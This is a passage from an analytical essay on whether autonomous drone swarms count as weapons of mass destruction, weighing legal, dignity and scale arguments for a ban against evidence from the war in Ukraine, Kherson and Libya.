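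### The specialists' response and the fentanyl order

No WMD specialist appears to have published a detailed reply to Kallenborn, and the best account of their reaction is his own. When Russell said on the podcast that he had met a lot of resistance to the label, Kallenborn said that some colleagues associated it with Iraq and that others thought only nuclear weapons deserved it. He agreed that nuclear weapons should have priority but found none of the objections convincing. He was encouraged that a study from the National Defense University, which trains senior American officers, discussed his idea at length, though he didn't think the study endorsed it.

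The label has since spread without some of Kallenborn's qualifications. In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), Jutta Weber wrote that autonomous weapons have "the potential of weapons of mass destruction". In *Swarming Drones*, a later handbook chapter, Kallenborn himself called drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction", without requiring them to be fully autonomous. He also wrote there that Israel used a drone swarm in combat in May 2021. Taken literally, these two claims would make Israel the first country to use this new WMD in war, which few people would accept. His original, narrower claim is easier to defend.

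The most prominent recent attempt to widen the term concerned illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, which President Trump designated as a weapon of mass destruction in an order signed on 15 December 2025. The order described it as closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic. The National Defense University's centre for the study of WMD had considered this idea in 2019 and seen no evident need or net benefit, according to Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025).

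The order is a useful guide to what Kallenborn's proposed declaration on swarms might achieve. Del Terzo and Dunne point out that a president can't change a statute this way, though he can change what government agencies do. If the courts accepted the label, it could help prosecutors seize traffickers' property permanently and could let soldiers take part in some domestic law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) warned that it could lead to abusive military action. One expert told PolitiFact that the order "has absolutely no meaning" in international law. An American declaration about drones would likewise not bind other governments, although they might copy it.

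Fentanyl also shows why a large death toll isn't enough to make something a WMD. It killed about 48,000 Americans in the year before the order, and a kilogram contains roughly 500,000 lethal doses. But Del Terzo and Dunne note that the deaths come from millions of separate sales, by dealers who would rather keep their customers alive. They compare fentanyl to handguns, which also kill huge numbers of people one at a time but aren't WMD. Russell's drones would also kill people one at a time, but in a single attack ordered by a few people who intended every death. If such an attack is possible, the label fits a drone swarm much better than it fits fentanyl.

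## Grounds for and against a ban that do not rest on mass destruction

Most organisations that want to ban autonomous weapons don't call them weapons of mass destruction, and their objections would apply even to a single machine. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, sorted the case against them into doubts that machines can obey the law of war, the principle that a human should decide whether to kill, and fears about global stability. Russell's argument is mainly about stability, while Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots rely mostly on law and principle.

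### Mistaken and unlawful attacks

*Making the Case* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, answers 16 common arguments against a ban. One is that better software will eventually let autonomous weapons obey the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch doubts this because fighters often hide who they are, so a soldier may have to judge a stranger's intentions from his tone of voice, face or movements. The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The usual test is whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack, and Human Rights Watch thinks programmers could not prepare a machine to make that judgement in every situation it might meet.

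This is a prediction about software, and it may turn out to be wrong. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes an argument that should last longer. It starts from the rule that whoever launches an attack must judge whether it is lawful in the circumstances. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, and so must be sure beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active.

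A commander can judge before launch whether a drone attack on a warship will be lawful, because a warship remains a military target all day. But a soldier whom the drone could lawfully kill when it took off may be wounded or surrendering when it arrives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The ICRC wants to ban them, along with autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't predict. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants treaty negotiators to consider a ban on anti-personnel systems. A drone that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the ICRC's argument, but the commander would still need good evidence before launch that it could do so.

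### Who answers for a mistake

Human Rights Watch argues that if an autonomous drone mistakes a family for fighters and kills them, probably nobody will be held responsible. A court can't punish the drone, which had no criminal intent. The commander didn't order that particular attack. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing, but this rule is hard to apply when the subordinate is a machine that can't commit a crime. The programmer may not have foreseen the attack. Relatives could try to sue, but American law largely protects the government, and manufacturers who follow its specifications, from such lawsuits.

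In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, Russell reports that defenders of the weapons see no new accountability gap, because whoever launched the attack acted with either criminal intent or criminal negligence. Their reply leaves out cases in which everyone took reasonable care. But armies often punish nobody when a human pilot makes an honest mistake, so autonomy would probably widen an existing gap rather than create one.

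The legal gap hardly matters in Russell's scenario. Human Rights Watch accepts that someone who sends out a robot with the intent to kill civilians is directly responsible, so the difficulty would be finding out who sent it.

Campaigners also invoke the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties on the law of war. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because existing treaties cover them only in general terms. The group points out that governments banned blinding lasers partly out of shared horror, without agreeing that the lasers broke existing law. Critics answer that the clause only fills gaps in existing law, and that there are few such gaps.

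It is also hard to establish what the public conscience requires. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which 68% of Americans with a view on the weapons opposed them, as did 73% of active-duty military personnel. The 68% appears to come from Carpenter's survey, in which 55% were opposed when the undecided were included. Support also changes with how pollsters describe the weapons, so these figures are a weak basis for a legal prohibition, but they do show that soldiers share the unease.

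### The objection from dignity

Like the objection in *Immoral Code*, the argument from dignity doesn't depend on mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a killing can violate human dignity because of how the decision to kill was made, regardless of who died. The developers of an autonomous weapon have reduced the victim to data points long before the weapon finds him. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has likewise called killing by machines without human control "morally repugnant" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

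Some people in the arms business and the military share this feeling. Russell recalls that in 2016 the chairman of the defence company BAE Systems called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide to kill. A year later Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that he didn't think it reasonable to put robots in charge of decisions to kill.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer answer the objection that the victim is equally dead whether killed by a human or a machine. They argue that the difference matters to the person dying, who has a right to be recognised as human, and even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier carries the burden of having killed, that society may lose touch with its own humanitarian norms.

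The reply about society is more convincing than the one about the victim. An artilleryman who shells a position on a map doesn't recognise his victims as individuals either, and few people object to artillery for that reason. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that he, or his commander, at least decided to attack that place at that time. But a commander who releases an autonomous drone over a battlefield also makes a decision, so they need to explain how specific a human decision must be.

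Protecting dignity might also mean that more civilians die. If strikes approved by humans would kill ten civilians and autonomous strikes only five, someone who rejects the autonomous ones on principle has to accept five more deaths. Human Rights Watch's best answer is that an army can usually use the same sensors to aim more precisely while a person approves each attack. This works less well if the enemy jams the link to that person, or if the person can't respond in time.

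### The case for existing law and better targeting

The American government has long argued that the law of war is already adequate. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls it a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In another submission to the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) listed ways the technology could protect civilians. Munitions could destroy or disable themselves, commanders could have better information on where civilians were, and automated targeting could be faster and more accurate. Soldiers might also have less need to fire immediately in self-defence. Russell attributes the same argument about accuracy to the British delegation.

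Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, set out the American position in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He denied that there was a sharp line between human and machine decisions. A fighter pilot already relies on software to identify what is around him, and if it indicates that an enemy aircraft is about to fire, he will almost certainly shoot. Ford concluded that the judgement people exercise when they design and deploy a weapon may matter more than their control over it at any given moment.

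He also thought that lethal autonomy might be quite defensible in some settings, such as a tank battle in the desert or a duel between underwater vehicles. He wrote that whether machines make correct decisions is an empirical question that tests could answer. The United States reviews each new weapon to check that its forces can use it lawfully, and he saw no reason why such reviews could not deal with autonomous weapons. Humans and states would remain responsible for how they used these weapons.

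Ford doubted that a ban would work, because inspectors would have to examine secret software that a government could change as soon as they left. He also expected the rules to "work best where you needed them the least", since scrupulous governments would obey while Russia and China cheated or stayed out.

Ford is right that campaigners should not assume that machines will always be worse than people, since human soldiers make terrible mistakes. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from Scharre's think tank CNAS, similarly argues that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the limits of today's technology. But Ford's examples of acceptable autonomy involve tanks, aircraft, missiles and submarines, so they don't count against a ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch adds that armies don't limit weapons to the uses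 their defenders describe. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe strikes on isolated desert targets, but armies used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

Ford also does not discuss a few people launching a huge number of weapons. A legal review determines whether the army buying a drone can use it lawfully. The drone might pass, and someone who doesn't care about the law might then buy 100,000 of them.

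In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell found a different omission in the American argument. She pointed out that rules about whom soldiers may attack apply once a war has begun, but don't make it lawful to start one. A government that used very accurate drones in an illegal invasion would still be breaking the law.

### Why Russell thinks the accuracy debate is misguided

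Russell objects that both sides concentrate on how well a machine aims and neglect how people will use it. The claim that autonomy protects civilians assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. He thinks armies may use them more often and against different targets, and that other groups will use them too.

If *n* attacks each kill *d* civilians on average, the total killed is *n* × *d*. If autonomy halves *d* but makes attacks so cheap and safe for the attacker that *n* triples, civilian deaths rise by half. Tests of the kind Ford suggests could measure *d*, but they would provide very little information about *n*. And if the attacker wants to kill civilians, a more accurate weapon will raise *d*.

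This is also why Russell calls the campaign's early emphasis on accidents, which better software could address, a strategic mistake. He is right about this weakness, which may make accidents a poor argument for finishing the talks, but "mistake" seems too harsh. By his own account, the fear of accidental attacks was one of the main reasons the CCW took up the subject in 2014. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, credited Human Rights Watch's first report with focusing a debate that had confused autonomous weapons with piloted drones and covered many different objections. The early campaigners needed a problem that existing law covered, and harm to civilians was one.

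### Which argument would help a campaign most

Rosert and Sauer agree with Russell that better technology could make the argument about accidents obsolete. They add that this argument implies machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians, and that it could lead governments to restrict the weapons to places without civilians instead of banning them. They would put the argument about dignity ahead of the one about mass destruction. They expect people to react viscerally to the dignity argument, which would still hold however much the software improved.

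Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, developed their advice by comparing the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They found that the first two had simple messages about injuries that anyone could imagine. Landmine campaigners also had photographs of people who had lost limbs. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, since a person shot by a machine looks the same as a person shot by a soldier. *Slaughterbots* gave campaigners pictures, but fictional ones. Rosert and Sauer worried that the phrase "killer robots" already made the problem sound futuristic and therefore less urgent.

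Campaigners against landmines also drew on some of the stigma of weapons of mass destruction, arguing that mines too threatened masses of people, killed indiscriminately and tended to escape their users' control. Only the first comparison fits Russell's swarm well, because he fears a weapon that obeys its owner and chooses its victims. The campaigners also cited studies showing that mines had little military value, whereas Russell tells governments that the drones would be extremely effective. His argument works only if a government worries more about facing the drones than it hopes to gain from owning them. He recalls that after his 2015 talk the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted with him, but the Americans and British were not.

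This research supports Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis better than their remedy. Both of the earlier campaigns they chose had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how often similar methods fail. They also acknowledge that it doesn't reveal which part of a strategy matters most. Some evidence suggests that their preferred message appeals to people. In a 2015 international survey that Human Rights Watch cites, the most common main reason for rejecting the weapons, given by 34% of all respondents, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. But those who already hold that view may not be the people a campaign needs to persuade. An experiment could show undecided people, or officials, a message about dignity, accidents or mass killing and compare the results, but nobody appears to have published one.

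### Whether dignity and mass destruction fit together

Better recognition software would make Russell's swarm more dangerous but would not affect the strength of the dignity objection. Campaigners can therefore combine the dignity and mass-destruction arguments without relying on the technology remaining poor.

The dignity argument, unlike Russell's argument about numbers, applies even when one machine kills one enemy soldier on a battlefield. In Russell's massacre, a human being has deliberately decided who should die, so someone who objects only to the absence of human judgement misses most of what is wrong with the attack. The dignity argument still applies to the victims, because a swarm that hunted people by sex or ethnicity would be treating them as data points.

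The arguments also overlap on whether people would carry out an attack. Human Rights Watch shares Scharre's worry that machines would obey a leader whose soldiers might refuse to attack civilians. In Russell's argument, the need for pilots limits the size of an attack. Those pilots might also refuse to take part, so autonomy removes both the limit on size and the possibility of refusal.

The dignity argument supports requiring a person to decide on each killing. This could also solve Russell's problem of scale, because the number of operators would again limit the size of an attack. A looser rule might let one commander approve an area and a time and then release 10,000 drones. Some governments might call that human control, but it would not limit the size of an attack.

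Supporters of the mass-destruction argument and the dignity argument would be most likely to disagree over a compromise. Russell has discussed a ban on only the smallest anti-personnel weapons, which might prevent the swarms he fears. He concedes that such a ban would lead people to accept the principle that machines can decide whom to kill, which is what those who argue from dignity want to prevent.

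## Do large numbers of drones mean large numbers of dead?

Whether a million drones could kill a million people depends on how many of them arrive, find someone and work. Nobody has used the weapon Russell describes on anything like that scale, so there are no direct measurements. But Ukraine and Russia now make small attack drones by the million and use them every day, mostly with human pilots. Their war gives a rough idea of how many people get hurt for each drone launched.

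### What fits in a container and what $25 million buys

A 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres. A million drones in one container would have 67 cubic centimetres each, the volume of a cube about four centimetres wide. That leaves no room for packaging or any way of getting them out. The container can carry about 27 tonnes, so each drone could weigh no more than about 27 grams, including its battery and explosive.

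Flying machines of roughly that size exist. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that some quadcopters in 2015 were only 3 centimetres across. The difficulty is adding a computer that can recognise people and a battery that can run it. Weaver thought in 2017 that he could fit the computer, its sensors and two phone cameras into a package the size of a sugar cube. In 2022, Russell still thought a fully autonomous quadcopter had to be about 50 centimetres across. If each took up a box 50 centimetres square and 10 centimetres deep, the container would hold about 2,700, and a million would fill more than 370 containers. One large cargo ship could carry that many containers, but a few people could hardly store and open them unnoticed.

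The film's price is easier to defend. At Weaver's $200 a drone, the salesman's $25 million buys 125,000 drones, enough to kill half of a city of 250,000 people, but only if every drone kills a different person. Weaver's rough estimate started from an airframe and camera costing about $45 and assumed a long production run and a budget of $10 million. If that $10 million came out of the same $25 million, the buyer would get 75,000 drones.

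Real prices are of the same order. The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes one that cost about $400. At that price, $25 million would buy 62,500. FPV drones are much bigger than the ones in the film and usually can't find a target by themselves, so a small autonomous version might cost more, though mass production might make it cheaper. At £6 each, the price Russell once imagined, the same money would buy about three million, but no known armed drone is nearly that cheap.

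### From drones launched to people killed

The expected number of deaths is the number of drones launched multiplied by p, the average probability that a drone kills someone. That probability is the share of drones that arrive, multiplied by the share of arriving drones that find a person they can reach, multiplied by the share of those that kill someone.

The shares in this table are only illustrations, because nobody has published measurements for such a weapon.

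| Arrive | Find a person | Kill | Deaths from 125,000 drones | Deaths from 1,000,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 64,000 | 512,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 15,600 | 125,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 625 | 5,000 |

The death toll falls quickly because a drone has to succeed at every stage. If each stage works half the time, only one drone in eight kills anybody, and the attack that the salesman says would kill half a city would kill 6% of it. The assumptions in the third row don't seem extreme for an attack on people who are mostly indoors in a place with some defences, but under them only one drone in fifty kills anybody.

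Russell could reply that the attacker can buy more drones. Killing 100,000 people under the assumptions in the last row would take 20 million drones, which would cost $4 billion at Weaver's price. Several governments could afford that, but no terrorist group could. The reply is therefore a good one for governments, and the uncertainty about these shares matters most for the part of Russell's argument about militias and rich individuals.

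The calculation also assumes that no two drones target the same person. If 125,000 perfect drones each picked a victim at random from 250,000 people, many would pick the same person as another drone, and about 98,000 people would die, roughly a fifth fewer than if every drone had a different target. Drones that shared information could avoid this duplication.

Russell's suggestion of sending three drones in case one fails makes sense for killing a particular person, but a fleet used that way would kill fewer people in total. If each drone works 80% of the time, 125,000 drones would hit 100,000 targets when sent one to a target, but about 41,000 when sent in threes.

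### Millions of drones against soldiers

Ukraine and Russia already produce drones in the quantities that Russell imagined. At the end of 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million drones a year. By July 2026 he claimed that Ukraine was making ten million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make eight or nine million FPV drones in 2026, not counting other types, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. The article also reports that Ukraine's general staff expects Russia to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, about three million more than the year before.

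These estimates come from one side of a war, and a president has an incentive to overstate them. Procurement data are consistent with them, though. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that deliveries through the ministry's purchasing agency had grown almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025. That figure covers one buyer's deliveries, not national production as the headline suggests. Even if the true totals were half what officials claim, the two countries would still be making millions of attack drones a year.

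*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% in September 2026. *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October. The ministry requires a video of every hit, and a separate government body checks it. But each hit earns the unit points that it can exchange for more drones and other equipment, so units have a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

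The ministry doesn't separate the dead from the wounded or publish how many drones its forces flew, so outsiders can't calculate a true hit rate, only a cruder ratio of casualties to drones made. If Firsov is right about the year's production, Ukraine made between 6.5 and 7.3 million FPV drones in those 298 days. That is one Russian casualty for every 22 to 24 drones made, or about $9,000 worth of drones per casualty at Chiu's price.

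This ratio could understate or overstate the danger from each drone. Many of the drones attacked vehicles, guns or other drones, and others were still in storage, so a drone flown at a soldier was more likely to hurt someone than this average. But the ministry's casualty count includes victims of larger bomber drones, which Firsov left out of his production figure. Civilians taken by surprise would be easier to hit than soldiers, who dig in, scatter and carry jammers. But the drones in Ukraine had trained pilots, who for now probably find people better than software does.

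Most civilians hit by drones survive. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, so about 15% of the casualties died. If the film's 125,000 drones hurt people at the Ukrainian rate and killed the same share of them, about 800 people would die, which is close to the figure in the last row of the table. The film's drones might be deadlier, since they aim at the head, but they would have to be about 80 times as deadly to reach the 64,000 deaths in the first row.

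Firsov also described how soldiers had adapted. Early in the war the Russians attacked in groups of 30 to 50, but now they send two to four men at a time, which he attributes to the number of drones. This change is good evidence that the average drone's chance of killing someone can fall as drones become more common, because people stop offering easy targets. The ministry's monthly figures fit this, though weakly. Ukrainian drones killed or wounded between 900 and 1,130 Russians a day in every month of 2026, with no clear rise despite the growth in supply. Without monthly figures for drones flown, we can't tell how much each drone's chances fell.

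Even so, at this rate drones would kill or wound about 370,000 Russian soldiers in a year. By Kallenborn's figures, that is close to the annual casualty rate from poison gas in the First World War. The UN's 1948 list of weapons of mass destruction includes gas but not artillery, which has also caused casualties on that scale.

Gas, artillery and Ukraine's drones all needed an army. Scharre estimates that drones at the front still need about one person each. Ukraine has shown that cheap drones can hurt hundreds of thousands of people over ten months when backed by a large force of pilots, factories and supply lines, but not that a handful of people could do the same in an afternoon.

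### The largest long-range attacks

Pilots' schedules do not limit long-range attack drones in the same way. These drones are more like small aircraft, and most fly to coordinates set before launch, so the two countries can send far more of them in one night than their pilots could steer by hand.

Ukraine's attack of 15–16 November 2026 was the largest that Russia had ever reported. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 drones, compared with the previous record of 1,254 on 29 October (The Jerusalem Post, *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*). ABC News could not verify the new figure (*Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026). Moscow's mayor said about 600 drones had headed for the capital. Officials in two southern regions reported nine people injured, six of them by debris that fell on a house,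 and ABC News reported no deaths in Russia that morning.

Other large attacks have killed people, but few relative to the number of drones. In August 2026 an attack with hundreds of drones killed at least six people, ABC News reported in *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026). Russian authorities said Ukrainian attacks killed at least 59 people in Russia in all of October, the month of the earlier record, though the UN monitors could not verify most of these deaths.

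Russia has kept up a similar pace for longer. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counted 2,500 long-range drones, including decoys, in the week of 11 to 17 May. The UN mission attributes 177 civilian deaths in Ukraine in October 2026 to long-range missiles and drones combined. Missiles carry far more explosive, so drones may have caused a minority of these deaths.

Few people died in these attacks partly because the drones were mostly aimed at refineries, factories and power stations, and a weapon aimed at an oil tank will kill few people however well it works. Defences also stopped many of the drones. The low death tolls therefore don't refute Russell's argument. The attacks do show that a state at war can now launch more than a thousand armed drones in one night, which few people expected when Russell spoke in Geneva. They also support the point that attacking with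 large numbers of drones doesn't require a machine to choose its targets, so long as the targets are buildings.

A few large bombs can still kill more people than many small drones. On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered to collect aid. The Ukrainian authorities counted 72 dead, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). Short-range drones had killed 68 civilians in all of October.

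### Drones hunting civilians around Kherson

The closest real case to the attacks in *Slaughterbots* is in and around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine just across the Dnipro River from Russian forces. Before the war it had about 283,000 people, nearly as many as the city where the film's $25 million of drones could kill half the population. Russian pilots there use FPV drones to chase individual civilians, a practice residents call a "human safari", and military channels on Telegram share the videos. ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026) describes attacks on pedestrians, children, taxis, buses and ambulances. Residents get no warning when a drone crosses the river.

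The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in May 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity. The attacks began in July 2024 and by then had killed nearly 150 civilians in Kherson and 16 other places, according to official sources cited by UN Geneva (2025). By October 2025 the commission had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions. It concluded that Russian forces had coordinated the attacks to drive people out of their homes, which amounted to the further crime of forcible transfer. UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the investigators examined about 500 public videos, confirmed where 247 were filmed, and interviewed 226 people. They could not reach a conclusion about Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks because they had no access to the occupied areas and got no answers from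 Moscow.

The attacks on Kherson Oblast are much better evidence than the battlefield figures for what drones do to civilians, and they caused few deaths per strike. In October 2026, the region's governor said that drones struck up to 6,500 times a week (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast*). A month earlier, officials had said that Russian fire of all kinds killed or injured about 20 people a day in the city. If drones had caused all of those casualties, there would have been about one for every 46 strikes. The comparison is very rough because it sets a peak week for the whole region against an average for the city, but it doesn't suggest that civilians were easier to hit than soldiers.

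Many strikes probably hit buildings or empty vehicles. People in Kherson have also had two years to learn to stay indoors, run for basements and travel under nets, and almost 80% of the pre-war population has left. Far more people would be in the open in a city that had never been attacked by drones, so the casualties in Kherson can't be used to estimate how deadly the first hour of an attack on such a city would be.

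It does support two other parts of Russell's argument. He imagined a swarm that controlled a city by killing a few of its people and frightening the rest. The commission describes something similar, though the Russians want the residents to leave rather than obey. Artillery, bombs and the 2022 occupation also drove people out of Kherson, so drones did not cause the whole exodus. Still, drones have made ordinary life there nearly impossible without killing a large share of the population, so the number of deaths is an incomplete measure of the harm.

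Kherson also shows that some people are willing to use such a weapon on civilians. Many Russian pilots there evidently haven't refused to, even though they can see each victim on a screen. Scharre and Human Rights Watch reasonably worry that machines would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. But the time and skill that each flight demands have probably limited the killing in Kherson more than the pilots' consciences have, and autonomy would remove that limit.

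### How much of this is autonomous

Nearly all of this drone warfare depends on pilots. AI is most commonly used to guide a drone in the last seconds of its flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming or a hill cuts the signal. This makes a hit more likely but saves very little of the pilot's time, because the pilot still does all of the searching and most of the flying. The number of pilots therefore still limits how many drones can attack, which is the limit Russell argues autonomy would remove.

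Some companies have automated more than that. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian firm, described software that can look for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank, recognise it and hit it with no pilot at the controls. According to the AI Incident Database's account of his work, no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. The account predates the reports of 2026, but it shows that designers have handed control to software one step at a time.

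Armies can also avoid jamming while keeping a human pilot. Many drones now trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, and a jammer can't block it. These cables somewhat weaken the argument, often made by analysts, that jamming will push armies towards autonomy. They let a human choose every target, although they don't help an army that is short of pilots.

The number of pilots would matter less if each could handle several drones at once. One pilot with five drones could attack on five times the scale, and a human would still approve each target. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens in Ukraine or how well it works. Such figures would be important because we could use them to estimate how much of the scale Russell describes an army could reach without autonomous weapons.

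Two recent reports describe drones that killed without a human decision. The older event became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around the middle of 2024 Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar had released ten drones in what they called "Terminator mode", in which the drones cut their communications, searched an area with onboard software, and attacked what they found. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

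Nobody filmed the strikes. The team sent piloted drones afterwards to inspect the area, and SOFX, a special operations website, reported that Kokhanovskyy put the losses at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If he is right, this was an autonomous attack on people. But the claim depends on the word of one drone maker and on the inference that his drones killed the soldiers whose bodies were found. The area was heavily contested, so someone else might have killed them. A couple of soldiers for ten drones would be a higher rate than the Ukrainian average, but a single test that the developer chose to talk about can't establish a rate.

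Kokhanovskyy's description doesn't suggest much selectivity either. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said of the area where the drones searched. Such a weapon is safe to use only where nobody on the owner's side is present. It is much cruder than the machine in the film, which spares everyone except its chosen victims.

There is more evidence for the later event. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported that an autonomous system running on a small Nvidia computer had guided it. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). But according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone selected a gas station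 as its target. If so, it was a frightening autonomous weapon, but one that chose a place to attack rather than looking for people.

Software that recognises gas stations only has to match a large, fixed object that looks much the same from day to day. Finding and following a person who hides is harder, and Russell's argument about mass killing depends on machines doing this on a scale of hundreds of thousands. As of late 2026, no independent body had confirmed an attack in which a machine chose a particular person as its target.

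### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Before these reports, campaigners most often cited the Kargu-2, a Turkish multicopter that can carry about three pounds of explosive. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

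Many readers took this as proof that a robot had killed people on its own initiative. Tangermann wrote in *Academics*, on the website Futurism, that drones were "already" making airstrikes with no humans involved in the decision. The campaigning researchers whose article he was describing declared that the "red line" of autonomous attacks on people had been crossed. Russell wrote in his essay that the fighters were autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged", where "autonomously" is his own addition to the quoted words.

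The panel claimed less than that. It described what the weapons were programmed to be capable of. It did not say that a Kargu-2 was operating without a human during any particular attack, explain how anyone could have known, or identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. Its sentence about the retreating fighters covers several kinds of drone, so readers can't tell which kind did what. The manufacturer's account, in which a human operator carries out the strikes, therefore remains possible.

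The attack may have happened as the campaigners think. A drone that destroys itself leaves few traces of who gave the order, so the lack of proof does little to show that a human was in control. But the case is too uncertain to be strong evidence, and even if it were certain, it would add little to the argument about mass destruction. Nobody has suggested that more than a few Kargu-2s were used in Libya, or that they killed more people than ordinary artillery could have.

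### Drone shows and armed swarms

Published numbers for "swarms" can refer to quite different things. The largest come from entertainment, such as the displays of more than 3,000 drones that Russell mentions. In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn wrote of Intel's 2018 show, "Give all 2,018 drones bombs and the collective certainly could inflict mass casualties".

The word "certainly" is too strong. If each drone could kill one person and succeeded as often as in the second row of the table, 2,018 drones would kill about 250 people. Under the last row's assumptions, they would kill ten. Larger bombs in a dense crowd could kill many more, but the death toll would then depend as much on the size of the bombs and the density of the crowd as on the number of drones.

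A display also avoids almost everything that makes an attack difficult. The operators choose the site, lay the drones out on a grid, and load a flight path for each one in advance. The drones get their positions from satellite signals that nobody is jamming. None of them has to find a target, carry a weapon or get past a locked door, and the organisers can cancel if the wind picks up. A show does demonstrate that one computer and a small crew can get thousands of cheap aircraft into the air together without collisions, which is relevant to Russell's claim about launching.

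The largest long-range attacks on Russia have used more than 1,300 armed drones, but these fly to fixed places. The largest reported group of drones that searched for human targets without an operator is the ten near Chasiv Yar. Anyone who predicts the future size of such groups from the size of choreographed drone displays is assuming that target recognition, power, weapons and reliability will scale as easily as choreography did.

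### Which of Russell's premises the wars support

His claim that armed drones would become cheap and plentiful now has very strong support. By his original count, ten million drones a year would fill ten containers, although today's drones are far too big for that many to fit. His claim that they would also be tiny has held up much less well. The forecast that people would use such machines to hunt civilians has come true in Kherson, though human pilots fly the drones there.

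There is less evidence that drones can work without operators, but it is growing quickly. Two years ago there were no public reports as detailed as those from Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia. It would be unwise to assume that recognising a person will stay difficult for long, given how fast AI has improved at other tasks. The sceptics' best arguments on this point are about today's weapons and may not apply to later ones.

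The weakest premise is that deaths would keep growing in proportion to spending. In Ukraine, additional drones still hurt people, but only a few for every hundred drones made, and the targets have changed their behaviour to avoid them. At that rate, enough drones could still cause a catastrophe, but it is much less likely that a small group would have the money and people to do it. A surprise attack on an unprepared city could hurt far more people per drone than the Ukrainian average, and no existing data can rule that out.

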